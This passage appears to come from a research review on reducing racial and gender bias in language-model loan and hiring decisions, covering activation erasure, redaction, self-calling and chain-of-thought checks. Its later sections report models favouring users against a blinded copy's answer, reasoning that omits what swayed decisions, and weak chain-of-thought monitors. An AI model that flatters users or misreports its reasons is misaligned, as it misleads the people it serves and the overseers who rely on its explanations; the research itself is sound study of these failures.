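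These methods are also harder than LEACE to use inside a working language model. The model's next layer needs activations in their original format, but these methods produce a new list of numbers, which the researchers read with newly trained classifiers. The autoencoder's decoder can convert those numbers back if it is given a value for the erased feature. A bank could enter the same race for every applicant, so that the model treats them all as, say, white.

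### When the feature is associated with the task

Erasing a feature across a whole dataset can leave it detectable among similar cases. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that even if gender could not be detected across all their biographies, it might still be detectable among nurses. To prevent this, they trained each classifier on biographies from a single profession.

This may explain a result in Belrose and colleagues' tests on the same kind of biographies. They measured the typical difference between the shares of men and women whose profession a classifier identified correctly. LEACE reduced it from 0.198 to 0.084, but when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the difference rose to 0.158. LEACE had made the mean activations equal for men and women overall, which doesn't make them equal within a profession such as nursing, so the retrained classifier could use the remaining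 differences.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no eraser can achieve both kinds of equality if the feature is associated with the task and the activations must remain useful to linear predictors of the task.

Suppose that in the bank's records, 80 percent of white borrowers and 60 percent of Black borrowers repaid their loans. Take any linear score that the bank might compute from the erased activations to predict repayment. If the score reveals nothing about race beyond what repayment does, its average depends only on whether the borrower repaid. Call this average g₁ for those who repaid and g₀ for those who did not. If π is the share of a racial group that repaid, then:

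group average = g₀ + π (g₁ − g₀)

difference between the groups = (π_white − π_Black) (g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness across all borrowers requires this difference to be zero. The repayment rates differ, so g₁ must equal g₀, which means the average score is the same for borrowers who repaid and those who did not.

With g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 0, for example, white borrowers average 0.8 and Black borrowers average 0.6. An eraser could make these averages equal by adding 0.2 to every Black borrower's score. But then Black borrowers who repaid would average 1.2, compared with 1.0 for white borrowers who repaid, so the score would reveal race among people with the same record.

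Nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict, as He and colleagues show. If the activations are independent of race but still carry information about repayment, they must reveal something about race once you know who repaid. This is a version of a known conflict in fairness research, where a classifier generally cannot give all groups equal average scores and also give equal scores to people with the same outcome.

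The conflict also partly explains why nonlinear erasure removes useful information. Most nurses are women, so anyone who can read "nurse" from a biography's activations can guess the person's gender better than chance. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure removed more useful information when they strengthened the association between race and sentiment in a set of tweets. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which biased their estimate of the dependence, but He and colleagues' proof suggests that some loss would remain even with a perfect estimate.

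### Tests on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested their argument on models that process images. Their main dataset contained 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to hide was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without.

The table shows how well different predictors ranked the images. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every image with the condition ranked above every image without it. The last column is for He and colleagues' variant of LEACE, which makes the means equal among patients with the same diagnosis instead of across all patients.

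| Test | No erasure | LEACE | Within-diagnosis LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube given the diagnosis, linear predictor | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube given the diagnosis, best predictor | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE left information about tubes in the activations beyond what the diagnosis provides. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best predictor of tubes still scored 0.771. Two common checks did not detect this information. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. A predictor that saw only the erased activations scored 0.804 across all patients, lower than the 0.886 one can get by guessing "tube" for every collapsed lung.

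Most of that leak came from nonlinear information, which neither LEACE nor its within-diagnosis variant removes. The proof concerns only linear predictors, and the linear leak was small. When the researchers fitted LEACE to the same images they tested, a linear predictor scored only 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. The variant reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483, about chance. Its main advantage was that it preserved much more of the linear information about the diagnosis.

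Another method made the leak worse. It subtracts the average effect of tube status from each image's activations, without accounting for diagnosis. Because most patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, this average includes the effect of the collapsed lung. Subtracting it shifts images with tubes too far, which creates a new difference between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. Across three models, a neural network's score for detecting tubes within a diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than without erasure.

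A second test used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, the hidden attribute was still readable among photos with the same task label, with average scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The within-task variant lost less task information than LEACE when the two attributes were strongly associated, but across all pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

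The X-ray results depend on one pair of conditions, and each test set had only 34 images that showed a tube without a collapsed lung. None of the models processed text. But the proof applies to any activations, including those of a language model that reads loan applications.

### Choosing the examples

The bank can avoid the conflict by fitting the eraser to counterfactual pairs instead of past applications. Race is associated with income, debt and repayment in past applications but not in the pairs, so an eraser fitted to the pairs can make the means equal both overall and among borrowers with the same record. The eraser removes the average effect of the words that state the applicant's race.

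Erasing a feature is closer to what an instruction to disregard it is meant to achieve, since the model can still use everything else in the application. It also leaves proxies such as addresses in place.

LEACE also removes only the average effect of those words. If stating that an applicant is Black makes the model judge one missed payment more harshly and another more leniently, the average effect may already be zero. LEACE would then change nothing, and race would still affect both decisions.

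## Erasure applied to models that make decisions

Hiding race from a probe helps the bank only if it also changes the model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested this on the hiring prompts where instructions had left gaps of up to 12 points between Black and white candidates. They edited the activations of the four models with public weights, and most of the gaps nearly disappeared.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

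Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on simple made-up texts whose names suggest race, and average the activations for each racial group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to get a direction u of length 1.
3. Find how far each group's average lies along u. The midpoint between these two positions is b.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move the activations h to position b along u.

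For a single feature, the formula is:

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

Suppose the group averages lie at 4 and −2, so b is 1. If a candidate's activations lie at 3.5, the formula subtracts 2.5 times u and moves them to 1. It also moves activations at −2.7 to 1. The parts of the activations that don't lie along u stay the same.

Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. If the race and gender directions are not exactly perpendicular, correcting one slightly shifts the other.

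Simply removing the direction would move everyone to 0 instead of b. That makes little difference if the averages are 4 and −2, but if they are 54 and 48, 0 is far from anything the later layers normally receive. In early trials, simple removal worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but badly damaged the two Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large.

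### Results in hiring

The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, before and after the edit. Each figure is an average over the four texts against bias. In the middle column, the résumés had no names and only a college suggested race. In the last column, the prompt described General Motors and asked for only about the top 10 percent of candidates.

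| Model | Details about Meta | Meta, colleges only | General Motors, selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 |

The gap shrank in all twelve comparisons, usually to less than 1 point. The largest average gap that remained was for gender. With the details about Meta, Mistral's interview rate was 6.8 points higher for women than for men before the edit and 2.4 points higher after it.

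Larger gaps remained with some of the individual texts. With the text adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, which rules out discrimination in either direction, the edited Gemma-3 12B selected alumni of the mostly white colleges for interviews 4.5 points more often. Chance may explain some of these differences, because each rate is based on only about 220 decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 unedited models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 points in favor of names associated with Black people. A remaining gap of 2 points is about as large as the gaps some models show without any edit.

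Every prompt still contained one of the texts against bias, so the results don't show how well the edit works without an instruction.

The edit did little harm to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

### When only a college suggests race

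Karvonen and Marks found the race direction using names, but the edit also reduced the gaps when the résumés had no names and the only sign of race was an alumni network. This suggests that the models turn both kinds of signal into a similar internal representation of race. Editing that representation can therefore reduce the effect of a proxy that nobody thought to delete from the résumé.

The model can still read the college after the edit. A preference for Georgetown based on its prestige should mostly remain, provided the race direction doesn't also encode prestige. This is an advantage over deleting the college, which would also remove legitimate evidence.

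However, a proxy can affect a decision without the model representing race at all. For example, a model might have learned to associate an address with missed payments, and editing the race direction would not remove that association. The experiment tested only one kind of proxy, with two colleges in each group.

### Equal rates and the blinded baseline

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With the details about Meta, Gemma-3 12B interviewed 48 percent of white candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates before the edit, and 67 percent of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing the gap would only require a rate between 48 and 59 percent, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient with everyone.

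Mistral changed in the opposite direction. Before the edit, it selected 34 percent of white candidates and 46 percent of Black candidates for interviews. After the edit, it selected about 33 percent of both. With the simple prompt, no model's average acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 percentage points, so a bank that tested the edit only on short prompts could miss this side effect.

Karvonen and Marks did not compare the edited models' decisions with the blinded baseline. Christian and Mazor found that instructions moved decisions further from that baseline even as the gaps shrank, and the edit could do the same.

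The edited decisions may differ from the baseline because the edit gives every candidate a value halfway between Black and white, which is not the same as leaving race unstated. Some models treat people as white by default, so their activations for a résumé without a name may lie near the white average instead of the midpoint.

The midpoint edit also covers only the features the developer chose. Karvonen and Marks edited the directions that separate Black from white and men from women. The models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* also penalized disabled candidates, and correcting that would require a direction for disability.

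Other traces of race may also remain in the activations. Even LEACE left nonlinear information in place. In a test on celebrity photographs, He and colleagues found that it preserved 91.5 to 97.3 percent of what the original activations revealed about the hidden attribute among photos with the same task label. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove only the influence of race and gender on decisions, not all information about race and gender from the models. Equal interview rates can't show that the information is gone. In Tripathy and Buckmann's study, Gemma-3 12B approved mortgages equally often for both races, but its activations still differed by race.

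### A learned subspace that transfers poorly

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different edit. They used two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, which read short profiles of applicants to universities or jobs. A university profile gave the applicant's name, grades, and numbers of clubs and recommendation letters.

To measure bias, they gave the model each profile of qualifications with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name, and counted each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. The bias score is the standard deviation of these four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if the model always accepts two of the groups and rejects the other two.

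They trained their race subspace to reproduce the effect of changing the name, and it took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's activations. They edited only the last token of the prompt, in a single layer, by replacing the part of each applicant's activations inside the subspace with its average over all races. They also tested whether a subspace trained on admissions decisions, with names in ordinary sentences, worked in other settings.

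| Model and test | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | +1.1 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | −12.5 |
| Gemma, from admissions to hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Gemma, from sentences to a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Gemma, from names to stated race | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

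On the tasks it was trained for, the edit removed 57 percent of Gemma's bias in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, the edit reversed the preference and made it stronger. The acceptance rate for Asian names fell from 83 to 20 percent, while the rate for white names rose from 50 to 85 percent.

The bias score alone overstates how well the edit transferred to other prompts. When the profile was a bulleted list, the edited model accepted only about 4 percent of applicants, and a model that rejects nearly everyone can't show much bias. When the prompt stated race, replacing all the activations at that position with an average worked about as well as replacing only the race subspace. Even the transfer to hiring is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 500 random dimensions also reduced the bias score, from 7.3 to 4.0.

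Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. A subspace trained on the bulleted list reduced bias in ordinary sentences from 10.9 to 6.4 and raised the acceptance rate by only 2 points. Nguyen and Tan find this puzzling because the two formats contain the same facts.

### Why the two edits differ

The size of the edit may matter. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction per feature in each layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed about a quarter of Gemma's dimensions in one layer. Such a large change can easily damage other information. In the original admissions test, deleting 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject everyone.

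Nguyen and Tan's edit also didn't change the name's own activations, so later layers could draw on them again and bring race back into the decision. Karvonen and Marks edited every token in every layer, which makes it harder for race to re-enter the decision this way.

The two teams also used different methods to find how the model represents race. Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace that changed the model's answers in a particular prompt, so the subspace may include whatever leads to "yes" or "no" in that prompt. The other team used the difference between group averages, which doesn't depend on the model's answers. That may help it work in other prompts.

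The choice of model may also matter. Nguyen and Tan attribute LLaMA's weaker results to a weaker representation of race, because swapping its race subspace matched the effect of changing the name at most 74 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Gemma. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that steering works better when the two groups are well separated along the direction between their averages. A developer could check this separation before trying an edit.

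No study has run both edits on the same models and prompts, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most. Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred from made-up texts to real résumés, but every decision tested was about whom to interview for information technology jobs. The same directions might not work for loan decisions.

### Medical notes and later tests

Longer and more complex cases may be harder to edit. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. In the small models Gemma-2 2B and 9B, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine and incarceration.

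When asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, Gemma-2 2B made 88 percent of them Black. Removing the race feature lowered this to 46 percent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64 percent. But on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, removing all the identified race features changed the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" by less than 3 percent. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial gap in four of five tests, though it overcorrected in the test on cocaine abuse.

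Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases race is spread over more of the activations and mixed with medical concepts. The autoencoders may also have missed part of how the model represents race. Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't use autoencoders to trace the racial difference in Gemma-3's activations to specific features either. The autoencoders' failure is therefore weaker evidence against affine concept editing, which doesn't need to find separate features for race.

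Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, offer another reason why edits may not transfer. They removed features from Gemma-2 9B that contributed to stereotypes about the race or gender of people in different professions. This weakened the stereotypes, but the model could still recognize race and gender from names. Some features that helped with one task did not help with another, and removing certain features related to education increased bias. They conclude that bias comes from mechanisms specific to each task. If so, a single edit may not cover all the decisions a bank makes.

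Two papers report partial success. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used steering to reduce six models' preference for standard American English over African American English. Steering did better than prompting on every measure, but one measure based on the probabilities the models gave to each dialect fell by only 7 to 21 percent. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) tested a model that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text. Steering with a race direction learned from one dataset made predictions on another dataset fairer in most settings.

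All these edits require access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too, but could not edit those models because their weights are secret. A bank that uses a commercial model would need the model's developer to make the edit. Otherwise, the bank can change only what the model reads.

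## Withholding the feature instead of asking the model to ignore it

A bank that can't edit its model's activations can still delete an applicant's race before the model reads the application. Two applications that differed only in stated race then become the same text, so the model's score f is the same for both:

group gap = f(x, absent, none) − f(x, absent, none) = 0

The blinded deviation is also zero, because the decision is now the blinded baseline itself. These zeros follow from the design, so they don't need to be tested. Experiments are useful for finding out whether the deletion was complete, what else it changed, and how well the feature can still be inferred from the remaining text.

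In their Japanese hiring test, Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace each candidate's name with a placeholder, which made the prompts for the man and the woman identical. The models still scored the two differently in 17 percent of pairs, and this difference was noise. The placeholder didn't raise or lower scores in general. But GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the redacted requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. A bank should therefore test how its model reacts to redacted text.

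### What the remaining text gives away

An application contains qualifications q and proxies p, such as a name or a college. If p differs between a Black and a white applicant with the same qualifications, deleting the statement of race leaves this gap:

remaining gap = f((q, p), absent, none) − f((q, p′), absent, none)

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a mortgage or a promotion. Each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped, so neither gender had better documents overall. The models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time when the documents stated each person's name and gender. When Rozado deleted the gender but left the names, they chose her 54.1 percent of the time. This removed only about a third of the preference for women.

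The original preference by race was tiny, and deleting the race label brought the choices close to parity even though the names remained. A likely reason is that names usually show gender more clearly than race. Rozado recommends masking names as well but did not test it.

Names are easy to find and delete, but other proxies are less obvious. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a particular ethnicity and gender. The models they tested could identify both almost perfectly. When 18 models compared each version with the original résumé, the win rates of the most and least favored groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually did best, while Indian and Malay candidates tended to do worst. In a smaller test that varied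 only the languages listed, the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

Deleting the languages would not solve the problem. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave 620 résumés the same line about languages and varied only the description of community work and interests. Models still identified the person's ethnic background 76 percent of the time. With the subtlest cues, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 percent, depending on the model.

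However, the models barely used this information when they scored the candidates. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models also shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a gap in shortlisting rates. A model can therefore infer a feature from a proxy without the feature noticeably affecting its decision, just as a probe can read a feature from activations that don't influence the output.

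Rewriting a text can also add traces of a feature. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from anonymous profiles, each paired with a male or female name. They deleted the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier could still reliably identify the résumés written for women, because the models used slightly different neutral words for men and women. The same could happen when a model that has seen an applicant's gender writes a redacted version of the application.

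Rewriting text more thoroughly does not always reduce bias further. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tried to stop models that judge answers from favoring their own. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this preference, but paraphrasing away all the stylistic cues could reverse the reduction.

### A redacted version in the same conversation

Christian and Mazor tested two ways of giving a model a redacted text. In the first, the user showed the model the full scenario and asked for a rewrite that left out race and gender. Christian and Mazor then inserted a correct rewrite as the model's reply, so the result would not depend on how well the model could redact. Next, the user asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to decide from the rewrite alone.

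This method made the effects of race and gender statistically insignificant but raised the average blinded deviation, to 7.25 logits for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 became more likely to say "yes" than when it was blinded, and Qwen became less likely.

One explanation is that the original scenario was still in the conversation. Its activations remain available while the model answers, and adding a clean version afterward does not remove them. But the conversation was also longer than the blinded prompt and worded differently. Christian and Mazor did not run the same conversation with race and gender missing from both versions of the scenario, so these differences may explain part of the deviation.

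The loss of statistical significance is also weaker evidence than it seems. The scores were now further from the baseline, and if they also varied more, a gap of the same size would be harder to detect.

### Consulting a blinded copy

In the second method, which they call self-calling, Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the copy's answer. The copy sees only that prompt, so if the prompt omits race, stated race cannot affect the answer.

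At first, the models could choose whether to use the tool. The table shows how often they did, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender not stated | 0 | 1 |
| Stated, no instruction | 0 | 3 |
| Do not discriminate | 1 | 0 |
| Ignore race and gender | 30 | 24 |
| What if you didn't know? | 8 | 35 |

The prompts the models wrote for their copies were often flawed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33 percent of its calls when told to ignore the information, and in 18 percent when asked what it would have decided without it. Qwen left them in 78 and 65 percent of its calls, respectively, and sometimes stated race or gender outright. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. Even under the instruction that worked best for GPT-4.1, only about 29 percent of prompts led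 to a call without gendered pronouns.

To find out whether a good redaction would help, Christian and Mazor supplied one. They showed each model the full scenario, a correctly redacted call and the copy's answer, then measured how likely the model was to say "yes". They did this for both possible answers from the copy and weighted the results by how likely the copy was to give each:

P(yes) = P_copy(yes) × P(yes after the copy's "yes") + P_copy(no) × P(yes after the copy's "no")

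Suppose the copy approves a loan 70 percent of the time. If the model answers "yes" 95 percent of the time after the copy's "yes" and 10 percent of the time after its "no", the model's overall approval rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5 percent, almost the same as the copy's.

Both models usually followed the copy. The blinded deviation was lower under all three instructions than with no instruction, which no other method in the study achieved. No preference between groups remained statistically significant.

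So the models can make good use of a blinded answer, but they don't reliably obtain one by themselves. If a bank uses a fixed application form, its software can delete the race field, send the rest to the model and use that answer directly. For conversations, Christian and Mazor suggest that a system could redact the earlier text and let the model continue from the edited version. Self-calling makes more sense when nobody knows in advance what a user will want the model to ignore.

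### When the copy sides against the user

Christian and Mazor also tried self-calling on the disputes. The copy read the same two accounts, but with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of ones that showed which side was the user's. When the models decided for themselves how to use the tool, Qwen almost never called it, and GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the instruction. The calls often contained too little information.

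When Christian and Mazor supplied the copy's answer, GPT-4.1 followed that answer 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it favored the other party. Qwen's rates were 94 and 89 percent. (The overall rate they report for Qwen, 85 percent, is lower than both, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or cover different cases.) For each model, the difference was statistically significant under all but one instruction. Both models still favored the user, but much less than with instructions alone.

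Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The models had instructions not to favor the user, and they also had the answer given by a copy that had read everything except which party was the user. They still departed from that answer more often when doing so helped the user. Better arguments on the user's side can't explain this, because each party was the user in half of the prompts.

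But a model could produce the same pattern without knowing that it is biased. Suppose it combines the copy's answer, which counts for c logits, with its own view of the dispute, which leans m logits toward the user:

P(follow the copy when it favors the user) = σ(c + m)

P(follow the copy when it favors the other party) = σ(c − m)

Here σ turns logits into probabilities. With c = 1.37 and m = 0.22, these formulas give GPT-4.1's rates of 83 and 76 percent. These values of c and m are only illustrative, since the real rates are averages over many disputes. They show that a model giving some weight to its own biased judgment will overrule the copy selectively, whether or not it represents that judgment as biased.

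The answer format may also contribute. Following a copy that favored the user meant answering "You", so a preference for that word over "Them" would have the same effect. The copy also answered with a letter, which the model had to match to one of the parties. If the model sometimes failed to do this, it may have given its own view instead.

The tool's description presented it as a way for the model to test how it would respond without the earlier context, and did not call the copy's answer unbiased. The model may therefore have treated that answer as a second opinion. One could test Christian and Mazor's interpretation on disputes between strangers, where a model might favor whichever account came first. If the model overruled the copy just as selectively there, the pattern would not be specific to pleasing the user.

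Selective overruling is a problem for the user whatever causes it, but self-calling at least lets anyone see it by comparing the copy's answer with the final one and reviewing the cases where they differ.

### Filtering the input with software

In the role-playing scenes, where characters revealed things they could not have heard or understood, Zhang used a program to withhold that information from the model. The program used the scene's record of what each character could perceive to replace every hidden event with the part the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across 11 open-weight models, net use of the hidden facts fell from 60.7 percentage points to zero.

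The zero again follows from the design, so it is less informative than the finding that characters used permitted information as often as before. Deleting hidden events entirely also stopped the leak, but characters then mentioned the observable part of those events in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent when the program kept it.

Models were worse at filtering than the program. Zhang had them list what the character could perceive, then answer from that list. This reduced net use by 65 percent on average, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the secret in 91 percent of its lists for speech the character could not understand. In another test, models that filtered the scenes themselves also removed too much. Use of permitted information fell by 29 points for speech and 41 points for private messages, compared with 3 to 4 points when the program filtered.

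The program works only if the record of who can perceive what is correct. Race is similarly easy to filter out of a loan form that has a separate field for it, but not as easy to filter out of a letter in which the applicant mentions it in passing.

### Rewriting the case before deciding

Free text usually needs a model to do the redacting. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, proposed a method called out-of-context prompting:

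1. The model rewrites the text to remove every sign of the feature.
2. A program picks a value of the feature at random, and the model adds it to the rewritten text.
3. The model decides from this new text.
4. The program repeats these steps several times and takes the most common decision.

If the first step removes the feature completely, the final text depends on the random value instead of the real one. Adding a value also prevents the model from assuming one itself, such as that an applicant of unstated race is white.

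Cotta and Maddison tested the method with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on tasks such as identifying toxic comments and telling nurses from surgeons by their biographies. They measured the largest difference between groups in how often the model gave a particular answer, comparing texts with the same correct answer where the task called for it. The method produced less bias than an ordinary prompt in 23 of 27 combinations of model, task and feature, while the best instruction they tried did so in 14. The method usually lowered accuracy only slightly, though in the worst case the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by 0.10.

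Rewriting can also delete details needed for the decision. To prevent this, in several tasks the model first guessed the correct answer from the original text and used that guess when rewriting. But the original text contains the feature, so the guess can bring some of the bias back.

The random values make the decision partly a matter of luck. If a bank used two races and three repetitions, all three repetitions would get the same race a quarter of the time, and the decision could depend on which race it was. The bank could avoid this by running the model once with each race and averaging the scores.

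The method also takes at least three requests per repetition, while an ordinary decision takes one. Cotta and Maddison used only one repetition with GPT-4 Turbo because of the expense. Self-calling also adds cost and delay, while deleting a field from a form costs almost nothing.

### When fairness requires knowing the feature

Christian and Mazor acknowledge that knowing a feature can sometimes make a decision fairer. This can happen when the same fact predicts different outcomes for different groups. Suppose that among loan applicants with short credit histories, 90 percent of recent immigrants would repay but only 70 percent of the others, because the immigrants have had less time to build a history. If a quarter of these applicants are immigrants, 75 percent would repay overall. A bank that requires an 80 percent chance of repayment would reject all of them if its model had no information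 about who was an immigrant, even though the immigrants meet its standard.

Withholding information from people can have similar effects. Leininger and colleagues cite work by Behaghel and colleagues on anonymous job applications in France, where participating firms became less likely to interview minority candidates when they couldn't see who the candidates were. This may be because recruiters who knew a candidate's background had made allowances for weaknesses in the résumé.

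A bank that hides race from its model may still need to record it. Rozado recommends monitoring outcomes by group even after masking, because proxies can lead to unequal treatment. The bank could keep applicants' race in a separate file that the model never reads, and use it to compare approval rates among applicants with similar finances.

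## What models say they ignored and what they did

A bank that can't withhold an applicant's race might read the model's chain of thought for each decision, or ask the model afterwards whether race mattered. Either check works only if the model's text reflects what affected its decision.

Karvonen and Marks tried the first check on Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned at length before answering. In one of their hiring setups, the model chose to interview Black candidates more often than white candidates, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points, although the prompt included anti-bias text. For 63 résumés, changing the signal of race or gender flipped the decision. The model's reasoning for those résumés never acknowledged either as a factor.

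Race or gender need not have decided all 63 cases. Models choose their words partly at random, and changing a name can send the reasoning down a different path even if the name is irrelevant to the outcome. For this reason, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that a single flip can't prove that a feature influenced that decision. They use many runs to calculate a minimum instead:

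R = (p − p₀) / p

Here p is how often the model gives a certain answer when the prompt includes the feature, and p₀ is how often it gives that answer without the feature. If a model approves 50 percent of applications that mention a guarantor, and 40 percent of the same applications when that line is removed, the guarantor contributed to at least a fifth of the approvals. We can't tell which ones, but the model should mention the guarantor in its reasoning for at least a fifth of them.

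Bürger and colleagues applied this to the small model Qwen3-8B, which diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. In the cases where the patient's sex had a clear effect, it contributed to at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses, but the model's reasoning almost never used it. Sex can be legitimately relevant to a diagnosis, and nobody had told the model to ignore it, so reasoning can omit an influence even when there is no obvious reason to leave it out.

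### Hints, passing remarks and inserted reasoning

In other tests, models often disclosed what had influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, to the model's own earlier choice, or to a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

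These rates depend heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues earlier found 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same responses raised his overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) used subtler cues and also tested something close to an instruction to disregard a cue. Seven models made everyday choices, such as which airline to book. The user then mentioned in passing a reason against the model's preferred option, such as criticism of the airline's labor practices. These remarks changed 31 to 53 percent of choices, depending on the model. Another model, told which remark to look for, read the reasoning and detected the remark's influence in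 only 16 percent of the changed choices.

An added instruction told the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing rather than background details the user mentioned in passing. The models still changed their choices almost as often, but detection fell to 5 percent. The instruction reduced mentions of the remark in the reasoning more than it reduced the remark's effect on the decisions.

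When the models rated essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing, a similar instruction reduced detection from 57 to 25 percent, partly because their reasoning sometimes discussed the irrelevant detail and then dismissed it. These figures cover only details that still shifted the average rating by at least half a point out of ten, so dismissing a detail in writing did not reliably stop it from affecting the rating.

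The reasoning was much more informative in other tasks. When models chose a software library, the monitor detected a remark's influence in 93 percent of changed choices. Duzan and Stickland also adapted some choices so that a model had to work out the remark's relevance, such as by tracing an airline through several companies to one that had withheld overtime pay. Detection on those choices rose from 12 to 51 percent. An influence is easier to detect when the model needs written steps to act on it, which it doesn't for a name on a résumé.

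Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it should leave out a particular item, such as Einstein. The sentence gave either an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. The targeted items fell from over 99 percent of lists to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and the reason.

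The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. The table shows how often each model gave the inserted reason, in percent.

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |

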